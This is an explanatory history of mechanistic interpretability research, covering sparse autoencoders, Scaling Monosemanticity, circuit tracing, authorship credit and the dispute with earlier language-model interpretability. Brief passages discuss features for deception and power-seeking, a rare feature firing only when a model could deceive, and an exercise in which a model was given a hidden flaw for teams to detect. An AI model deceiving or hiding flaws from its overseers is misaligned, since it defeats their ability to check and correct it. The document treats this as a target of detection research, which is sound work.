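*Zoom In* had claimed that similar features form in different networks, with mostly anecdotal evidence from image classifiers. To test the claim, Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer that differed from the first only in its random starting weights, then trained a dictionary on it. For each feature in the first model, they found the feature in the second whose activations on the same text were most similar. The median correlation was 0.72 for features and 0.46 for neurons.

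The features' effects agreed less well than their activations. The activations of the Arabic features in the two models had a correlation of 0.91, while their effects on the scores of all possible next tokens had a correlation of only 0.23. Both features promote Arabic tokens, but most of their effects are interference, which differs between models. In an extreme case, the activations of two features for abbreviated journal names had a correlation of 0.98, but their effects were negatively correlated. Both features promoted the full stop that comes next, and their other effects were noise.

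Two models with the same design and data provide only weak evidence of universality, as the team acknowledged. Features for base64, text in capitals and German had also appeared in studies of other models. This is better evidence, but researchers noticed those matches afterwards and did not count the features that did not match. The 2026 comparison of code models, *What, Where, and How*, found that circuits also match only partly between models.

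### What changed in the theory

Dictionary learning drops the neuron as the basic unit of analysis but keeps the idea that features are directions. It also keeps many of the older tests. Bricken and colleagues based their criteria for a good feature partly on those Cammarata and his co-authors had set out for curve detectors. They also used the 2021 path expansion to work out which tokens a feature promotes.

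Bricken and colleagues revised the picture of superposition. In most of the toy networks, features repelled one another and spread out fairly evenly, but in the real model they clustered. Elhage and colleagues had studied features that tend to appear together. Bricken and colleagues suspected that a more important cause of the clustering was features that promote the same next tokens, since these need similar directions to produce similar effects. The team also allowed that some features might have more than one dimension, which could explain why feature splitting seemed to have no end.

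The 2021 framework held that no coordinate of the residual stream is special, but in March 2023 Anthropic reported that some coordinates do stand out in trained transformers. The researchers provisionally attributed this to Adam, a common version of gradient descent that adjusts the size of each coordinate's updates separately. The framework had described the mathematics of the architecture correctly but left out the effect of the training method.

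### From thousands of features to 34 million

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues worried that their method would require too much compute for large models. An autoencoder with 100 features for each neuron in a 10,000-neuron layer would have about 20 billion parameters. It would also need a great deal of text to learn rare features, so training it might take more compute than training the model it was meant to explain. But they thought it was an advantage that much of the remaining work was "a difficult engineering and scaling problem", because large AI companies are good at solving those.

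Anthropic described much of the engineering in April 2024. With the 2023 method, large autoencoders often had many dead features, which never fire, or many nearly identical ones. The most important improvement was to let the directions vary in length and include that length in the penalty. The team also raised the penalty's weight, λ, gradually from zero over the first 5% of training and lowered the learning rate over the last 20%. It generally adopted changes that consistently lowered the loss by at least 1% or that simplified training without worsening the results. The new method worked for dictionaries of several million features, with fewer than 1% of them dead.

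The team also studied how best to use a fixed amount of computation. Training an autoencoder takes computation proportional to the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps. The researchers trained many small autoencoders to find the best balance between the two for each amount of computation, then extrapolated the trend to choose settings for larger ones.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied these methods to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model that Anthropic had released two months earlier. They trained three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model. The residual stream has fewer dimensions than an MLP layer, so training took less compute, and they expected the middle of the model to contain abstract features. The table gives the share of features that never fired on 10 million tokens and the number of features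 that remain.

| Features in the dictionary | Dead features | Remaining features |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 11.7 million |

The largest dictionary was 32 times the size of the smallest but had only about 11 times as many working features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variation in the activations.

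Many of the features were far more abstract than those of the one-layer model. One fired on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on images of it, although the team had trained the autoencoder only on text. Others responded to sarcasm, deception and errors in code. To check four easily described features, the team had Claude 3 Opus score about 1,000 activations of each against its description. Strong activations almost always matched, but the team noted that these four features were not representative.

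Researchers could also use the features to change the model's behaviour. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, recalls "Golden Gate Claude", a version of one of the company's models that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge in unrelated conversations because researchers had amplified the feature for it. Templeton and colleagues were cautious about what the features for deception and power-seeking implied, because a model that represents lying may be unable to lie, or may be able to but not do it.

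### From features to circuits

A list of features does not show how they work together. The graphs in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) show which features activate which others on a single prompt. Amodei gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which, together with a feature for capitals, leads to "Austin". Researchers had found only a small number of such circuits, all by hand, while Amodei expected a model to contain millions.

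Other groups had already begun to build circuits from features. In a study that Anthropic summarized, Marks and colleagues trained autoencoders on every layer of a six-layer model with 70 million parameters and measured which features mattered for a given answer. Human raters found the features in these circuits much easier to interpret than neurons, and removing a few of them could destroy the model's ability to do the task.

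Marks and colleagues also added extra nodes to the circuit for the activity that the autoencoders failed to reconstruct, so that nothing was missing. One drawback, Anthropic's researchers noted, is that an autoencoder with no features would leave all the activity in those nodes and produce a small, complete circuit that explained nothing.

### How the teams grew

Anthropic hired ten people for interpretability in 2023, and by April 2024 the team had 17 members. The team estimated that there were perhaps 50 full-time jobs in mechanistic interpretability worldwide, which would put about a third of them at Anthropic. It had groups for dictionary learning, attention and circuits. It was also planning a smaller group, shared with the engineers who train Anthropic's models, to look for architectures that are easier to interpret. This revived part of the plan to change the models themselves, although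 the team had concluded that SoLU was the wrong way to do it.

*Towards Monosemanticity* had 24 authors, six of whom had worked on the toy models paper. *Scaling Monosemanticity* had 26, of whom three had worked on the toy models paper (Tristan Hume, Tom Henighan and Chris Olah) and 14 had worked on neither earlier paper. One of the 14 was Cunningham, who had led the parallel work outside Anthropic. The later paper had more authors than the team had members a month before, so some of them probably worked elsewhere at Anthropic.

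Cammarata and his co-authors had spent months on ten neurons, whereas Trenton Bricken and his colleagues describe separate jobs for training autoencoders, collecting data on billions of tokens, building the interface for browsing features, and having Claude explain them. Henighan led the project and Olah gave general research guidance. The other authors wrote that it was hard to convey how much work Bricken and Adly Templeton had put into refining the algorithms and settings. Some of the work was still manual, and colleagues from across the company helped look through the features at a "Feature Party".

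Small-scale research continued. Neel Nanda, who did not work at Anthropic, trained an autoencoder on a different one-layer model before *Towards Monosemanticity* came out. He confirmed that many features were interpretable, and released two autoencoders and a tutorial. He could not have done the same with Claude 3 Sonnet, because Anthropic keeps the model private. Templeton and colleagues did not report the model's size and left the units off some of their plots, for safety and commercial reasons.

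### Objections

A serious objection is that the usual measures of success may not show much about the model. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) compared autoencoders trained on ordinary transformers with autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights. Their quality scores were broadly similar across model sizes and layers. A transformer with random weights has learned nothing, so good scores can come from patterns in the text alone.

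In a related check, Bricken and colleagues had shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer model and trained a new dictionary on the result. Many of its features fired on a single token, and the researchers could not make sense of most of the others. A person reading the features could therefore tell the shuffled model from the trained one, at least in this case. The two findings are compatible if automatic scores miss differences that human readers notice. That would be a problem for dictionaries with millions of features, which are too many for anyone to read.

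Better evidence comes from changing the features and measuring the effect on the model. In an experiment Anthropic reported in April 2024, Jack Lindsey set features in a four-layer transformer to zero or doubled them, then compared the damage with that from other changes of the same size. Changing features affected the model's predictions considerably more than chance would explain, though he called the results preliminary. The experiment supports the claim that the model uses these directions, but it doesn't show that people have labelled them correctly.

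Completeness is a bigger problem for the original safety argument. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. By those figures, the team had found about 3% of the concepts, or about 1% excluding dead features. The rest are likely to be rare, because Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts need larger dictionaries. But the feature that matters could be a rare one, such as one active only when a model has an opportunity to deceive someone. The abstract of *Scaling Monosemanticity* says that the set of features is incomplete and that the team has no rigorous way to test whether the features capture what the model computes.

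Feature counts may also exaggerate what has been found. In Nanda's replication, more than half of the features fired extremely rarely, and their encoder weights nearly all pointed in the same direction. He could not work out what that direction meant.

Understanding the features can also be expensive once someone has found them. In one strict test, a language model would predict every feature's activations from its written explanation, and the original model would then be run on the predictions. Bricken and colleagues estimated that this would cost $12,500 to $25,000 for 100,000 features and a single text of 4,096 tokens. They also doubted whether it would be satisfactory to leave the understanding of AI to AI, although they saw few other options.

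Elhage and colleagues also noted in 2022 that researchers might be able to understand a model on a narrow range of inputs, where few features overlap, but argued that safety claims need explanations that hold for every input, including unusual ones. The graphs of 2025 fall short of this standard because each explains only one prompt, partly as a result of interference weights. A graph showing that a model reasoned through Texas on one occasion does not rule out that it reasons differently on others.

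### The aim in 2026

Some of the research of 2026 no longer depends on a complete list of features. The July paper on verbalizable representations concerns only the small set that a model can put into words. If deliberate reasoning relies mostly on that set, searching it for deception may be more practical than searching a dictionary of a billion entries. This is still uncertain, given Nanda's doubts about some of the paper's claims. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* decomposes a model's weights instead of its activations, which avoids some of the uncertainty about whether features belong to the model or the text.

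The stated goal has also become more modest. Amodei compares it to a brain scan, a checkup with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, such as a tendency to lie or seek power. In one exercise, a team at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a hidden flaw, and several other teams tried to find it. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Such a scan does not require identifying every feature, but it could miss a problem. The complete list of features sought in 2022 was meant to rule that out. Anthropic aims for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

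## How few people did the work, and how much of the credit is theirs

Forty people co-wrote at least one of the Circuits thread, the 2021 framework and the toy models paper, and Olah is the only one who worked on all three. The contribution statements in *Zoom In* and the two Anthropic papers credit only nine people in total with the main research.

| Work | Authors | People credited with the main research |
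|---|---|---|
| Opening article of the Circuits thread, 2020 | 6 | Olah, Goh, Cammarata, Schubert |
| Framework for transformers, 2021 | 25 | Olah, Elhage, Nanda, Olsson |
| Toy models of superposition, 2022 | 16 | Olah, Elhage, Olsson, Schiefer, Wattenberg |

For the toy models paper, the table lists only the people who ran experiments. The other authors took part in the conversations that produced the theory. The first row leaves out research for later articles, which brought the thread's total to nine authors.

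The researchers wrote these contribution statements about themselves, so the statements are not independent evidence. Elhage and colleagues said they could not disentangle the contributions to the 2021 framework and gave only examples. Author order is a worse guide. Distill meant to list the thread's participants alphabetically, which puts Cammarata first. Elhage is listed first on the framework, although Olah led the project and drafted the text.

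### Who did what

In 2018 Olah began trying to understand neurons through their weights and built several tools to do so. Goh extended this work, explaining the mechanisms behind several neurons and finding the first motif. Cammarata then studied much larger and deeper circuits, including those of the curve detectors, and Schubert analysed the high-low frequency detectors. Petrov, Carter, Schubert and Cammarata built the software. According to Olah and colleagues, Olah also advised throughout and wrote most of the essay, while Cammarata helped develop its framing.

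At Anthropic, Olah developed the framework's basic ideas and discovered induction heads. Nanda improved the group's understanding of how heads combine, and Olsson studied dozens of neurons and heads in detail. Elhage found neurons that seem to clear information from the residual stream, which led the group to think of the stream as a communication channel. He also created the attention-only models, which Olah and Nanda analysed for the paper.

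The work on toy models was more evenly divided. Olah suggested the model, and Elhage ran the basic experiments with him. Elhage noticed that the number of dimensions per feature stuck at certain values, Olah defined the dimensionality of a single feature, and Schiefer and Elhage worked out the geometric shapes that explain those values. Wattenberg, the only author from Harvard, introduced the exact loss calculation used for the phase diagram. Jared Kaplan, a physicist and co-founder of Anthropic, thought of grouping the loss by how many features are active. He and Wattenberg independently saw that two features in one dimension was the simplest case to study.

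Toy Models of Superposition also records who shaped its argument about safety. Elhage saw that a complete list of features could be important, Amodei developed the point, and Hume explored ways of undoing superposition.

Olah had a large part in all three works, but other people produced several of the main results. He also drafted most of the text of each, which probably helps explain why the vocabulary stayed so consistent even though nearly all his colleagues changed.

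### What the group drew on

The researchers worked for well-funded companies. At OpenAI they studied InceptionV1, a network that Google researchers had designed and trained, using visualization methods that Olah had helped to develop at Google. Olah and colleagues wrote that all their work on InceptionV1 was indebted to Mordvintsev's early explorations of vision models.

Neuroscientists also helped them. In 2019, Brian Wandell pressed them on tuning curves, which show how a neuron's response changes as a stimulus changes, and on the importance of families of neurons. The team used both in arguing that the curve detectors really detect curves. The team got the idea of motifs from Nikita Obidin and Nick Barry, who introduced Cammarata to it.

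The 25 names on the 2021 paper include people who supported the research by building and running the systems it used. Most of Anthropic's technical staff had contributed to the system that trained its models. Tom Henighan and Nova DasSarma managed the computing cluster, and DasSarma helped run the unusual jobs that interpretability research needed. Elhage built Garcon with help from three colleagues. He and Olsson then used it to build an internal website where the team could edit a text and watch a model's activations and attention patterns change.

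The models in the paper were small, but Elhage and colleagues said that experiments on large models had informed the framework. A university group could have repeated the published analysis much more easily than the exploration that led to it. Amodei recalls that Anthropic's founders decided to make interpretability a central part of the company's direction and to focus it on language models, a choice the researchers could not have made alone.

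The toy models needed much less. Elhage and colleagues released notebooks that reproduce some of the main diagrams, and the outside researchers replicated the experiments from an early draft. The main advantages were probably time and knowledgeable colleagues. All sixteen authors took part in the conversations that produced the theory, and the contribution statement singles out thirteen of them. Piotr Indyk discussed possible connections between the results and his own field, and the proof of the limit on superposition relies on a theorem he had published with three co-authors.

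### Older sources of superposition

In 2016, Arora and colleagues suggested that the embedding of a word with several meanings may be a sum of vectors for the separate meanings. The vector for "bank", for example, would combine one for a riverside with one for a financial institution. They extended this to a large set of basic topics, which they called "atoms of discourse", with each word using only a few. Gabriel Goh, who later co-wrote *Zoom In*, applied the idea to other kinds of embeddings.

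Elhage and colleagues named Arora's work as the earliest reference to superposition in artificial neural networks they knew of. Meanwhile, researchers studying single neurons had begun to find polysemantic ones. A natural guess was that the other neurons in the layer show which meaning applies. This guess became the superposition hypothesis of the Circuits thread.

Neuroscientists had long asked how a group of neurons can represent many things. Suppose a brain area must represent sixteen items, four shapes in each of four colours. It could use sixteen neurons, one for each item, or eight, with four for shape and four for colour. It could also use only four neurons, each on or off, because they have 2⁴ = 16 possible patterns.

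Both the eight-neuron code and the four-neuron code have been called "distributed", but Elhage and colleagues distinguished between them. The eight-neuron code breaks an item into independent features. The four-neuron code represents more items than it has neurons, as superposition does, and it fails when two items appear together. If the pattern for a red triangle is 0011 and that for a blue square is 0101, the two together might produce 0111, which stands for something else. The researchers' theory depends on how likely two features are to occur together, which the neuroscience papers they knew did not treat as central.

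The proposed remedy also drew on earlier work. In neuroscience, sparse coding usually means that a brain represents an input with only a few active neurons. The interpretability researchers instead looked for sparse features spread across many neurons. Bruno Olshausen and others had developed algorithms for finding such features decades earlier, and Amodei describes the sparse autoencoder as an existing technique from signal processing.

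The 2022 paper added a clear demonstration that training can produce superposition, and a theory of when it happens. Elhage and colleagues did not claim to have invented the idea, and after publication readers told them about related work they had missed. One of these readers, Trenton Bricken, later helped lead Anthropic's work on dictionary learning.

### Language-model research before 2021

The mathematics of the framework also had precedents. The most striking was the set of paths that Dong and colleagues had already derived. Another was the logit lens, which a LessWrong user called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It applies a transformer's unembedding partway through the model to show what the model would predict if it stopped there, and it relies on the same additive structure of the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues went further by separating the stream into the contributions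 of individual heads.

Other researchers had been looking inside language models for years. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces this research to studies of grammar in neural networks from 2016. The field had its own workshop, BlackboxNLP, by 2018, and its own track at the main computational linguistics conference by 2020. By then, researchers had found attention heads that follow grammatical relations and neurons that respond to sentiment or syntax, and had often confirmed their findings by intervening on the model.

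Activation patching is one of the main tools for such interventions. A researcher runs a model on one text, replaces some of its internal activations with those from another text, and checks how the output changes. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit Vig et al. (2020) and Geiger et al. (2020) with first applying it to neural networks, but Nanda attributed the method to a 2022 paper in his popular guide to mechanistic interpretability.

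Causal abstraction, which Geiger and colleagues developed for neural networks, tests a proposed explanation by intervening on a network's internal activity. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it sums the first two and then adds the third. Given 4, 5 and 6, the network answers 15. The researcher replaces the activity thought to hold the first sum with the corresponding activity from a run whose first two numbers were 1 and 2. If the explanation is right, the answer should change to 3 + 6 = 9.

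Some researchers in this tradition want to reserve the word "mechanistic" for explanations that trace a complete causal path from input to output. This is a stricter test than reading weights and judging that they make sense, and Saphra and Wiegreffe note that most early work called mechanistic would not meet it. For example, induction heads explain how a model continues a repeated pattern, but not how it recognizes the pattern or how the later steps produce the prediction.

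The two traditions differed in whether researchers decided in advance what to look for. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Olah said that many researchers guess what a network contains and then look for it, which can miss things nobody expected. His example was CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with captions. About 5% of its last layer concerned geography, which he said he would never have guessed. His approach did differ from probing for known grammatical categories or testing a proposed algorithm, but the difference was not absolute, since the earlier researchers had also studied neurons without deciding in advance what they would find.

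### What spread, and in what form

By February 2023, 14 months after the framework appeared, Olah could list many follow-up projects by researchers outside the group. Several researchers had reproduced the results on induction heads, and Wang and colleagues had described a complex circuit of attention heads. Lindner and colleagues had built a tool that turns programs into transformer weights and can use superposition, and Black and colleagues had proposed a rival way of describing activations. Some of the first replications of the toy models came from people starting out in AI safety, such as Spencer Becker-Kahn, a scholar on a training programme for alignment researchers.

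The group's definition of the field spread too. The 2021 framework described mechanistic interpretability as reverse engineering, like turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Saphra and Wiegreffe found similar wording in the description of a 2024 workshop at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. The 2025 survey *Unboxing the Black Box* also traces mechanistic interpretability to the work on vision models.

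Training programmes and grants helped the field grow. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe a programme for alignment researchers, running since 2021, as a key way into interpretability for people from outside machine learning. They also report that charities linked to effective altruism had given millions of dollars for mechanistic interpretability. Popular guides often began their account of language-model research in 2021 or 2022, so many newcomers never came across the older work.

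Anthropic's choice of subject could also change what other groups studied. Saphra and Wiegreffe list eleven follow-ups from 2024 alone to the 2023 paper on sparse autoencoders. They add that language researchers had been using sparse encodings since at least 2018.

Some terms changed meaning as they spread. In *Zoom In*, a circuit is a set of features and the weights between them. Many later researchers use the word for a group of components, such as attention heads, that can reproduce a model's performance on a narrow task. A group can meet this definition even if nobody knows what feature each component represents, so counting papers that use the word "circuit" would exaggerate how widely researchers adopted the original idea.

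"Mechanistic" changed even more. Olah first used the term publicly in the Circuits thread, to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps. Saphra and Wiegreffe identify four meanings in use by 2024:

- research that finds the causal mechanisms inside a model
- any research that looks inside a model
- research by people from the community that grew up around the term
- all interpretability research, especially on language models

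Olah used the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the work from saliency methods. Researchers in the field have since adopted similar methods, so the term no longer marks that distinction.

### The dispute over credit

Amodei gives Olah the most credit, calling him one of the first people to attempt a truly systematic programme for understanding everything inside a network. He says people had assumed for decades that this was impossible. But he concedes that people have tried to explain neural networks for nearly as long as they have existed, and that Arora and colleagues described the basic idea of superposition. So his claim is mainly about the ambition of Olah's programme. Amodei ran the company that employed Olah and is an author of both Anthropic papers, and he acknowledges that what he saw at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic influences his view.

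In 2021, Olah told 80,000 Hours that other work probably shared the approach of focusing on features and how they connect, and added, "I don't want to claim it entirely for us."

Saphra and Wiegreffe accept part of the case for the group, calling the approach "crucial and novel" in computer vision, where interpretability had mostly meant saliency maps. They also say that the work on induction heads went beyond earlier studies of attention by explaining how pairs of heads work together. But in language-model research, they see the new community's goals and methods as a direct continuation of an existing field that the community did not engage with. Both had published on language-model interpretability by 2019, so they too have a stake in the dispute.

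The label's social effects came partly from where people published. Until mid-2023, researchers in the new community mostly shared their results on blogs, forums and chat servers, and at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against publishing at all, because they feared it would speed up dangerous AI. Many language researchers did not know the community existed. When the two groups met at academic conferences, the language researchers complained that the newcomers were reinventing old tools.

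The interpretability researcher Yonatan Belinkov made a well-known complaint about a 2023 paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others, not about Olah's group. The 2021 framework had discussed earlier research on attention heads and referred readers to a review of work on BERT. The charge that the label hid older work therefore applies better to the community that formed around these papers, and to its introductory guides, than to the papers. The framework was still open to criticism for treating much of that literature briefly, and Elhage and colleagues wrote that they could not do it justice.

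Neglecting the older work hurt the research. By 2019, language researchers had found that some probes seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones, so a probe's success did not prove what the model had learned. In 2025, researchers found a similar problem with sparse autoencoders, whose usual scores were broadly similar for trained transformers and for ones with random weights. Anthropic's team had made its own comparison with shuffled weights in 2023, but researchers who knew the literature on probes would have had a reason to insist on such checks from the start.

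According to *Unboxing the Black Box*, supporters of the new approach replied that detailed mechanistic explanations gave them deeper insight. Amodei sees resistance from academics as well. He cites reports that ICML rejected a very popular workshop on the subject for what looked like pretexts, though he is not sure the reports are true. Saphra and Wiegreffe put more weight on the habits of the new community, whose members preferred machine learning conferences and their own workshops to the established venues for language research.

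The two sides also disagree about how widely researchers have adopted the label, though neither gives a count. Saphra and Wiegreffe say that language researchers increasingly use it, partly because students and funders are drawn to it. *Unboxing the Black Box*, published a year later, says that academics have not broadly adopted the term.

### What would separate the group's effect from its time

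The most direct evidence of influence comes from researchers' own accounts of what led them to a project. The Conjecture researchers said that *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) inspired their work on sparse autoencoders, and Redwood Research and the team of Jermyn, Hubinger and Schiefer said it inspired their own toy models. The parallel work on sparse autoencoders by Cunningham and others shared this source, since Lee Sharkey of Conjecture was a co-author, so it is weaker evidence that researchers would have turned to the method without the 2022 paper. Both lines of work also drew on the older literature on sparse coding, which was available to everyone.

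Activation patching and causal abstraction are better evidence that parts of the field would have developed without Olah's group. By 2020, a year before the framework appeared, researchers were already using interventions to find out how language models compute their answers. Saphra and Wiegreffe name earlier studies of single heads but no earlier equivalent of induction heads. The group's strongest claim to originality in language models is therefore induction heads and the method of deriving them from weights, rather than the goal of studying how models work internally.

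The growth of the field is harder to attribute. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the new community with much of the field's popularity, but interest in language models was rising quickly at the same time, and grants brought in people who might otherwise have worked on something else. Interpretability research on language models was already growing before 2021.

A fairer test would compare papers from the two communities before and after December 2021, checking how often they tried to explain a computation step by step, whether they used the group's concepts or only its words, and whether they cited Arora and colleagues or *Toy Models of Superposition* for the idea of superposition. If language researchers who did not cite Olah's group moved towards the same questions at the same rate, the group's main contribution would have been a vocabulary and an audience. If the change began among people who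 had read its papers and spread from there, the case for a larger effect would be much stronger. Neither Amodei nor Saphra and Wiegreffe offer such a comparison.
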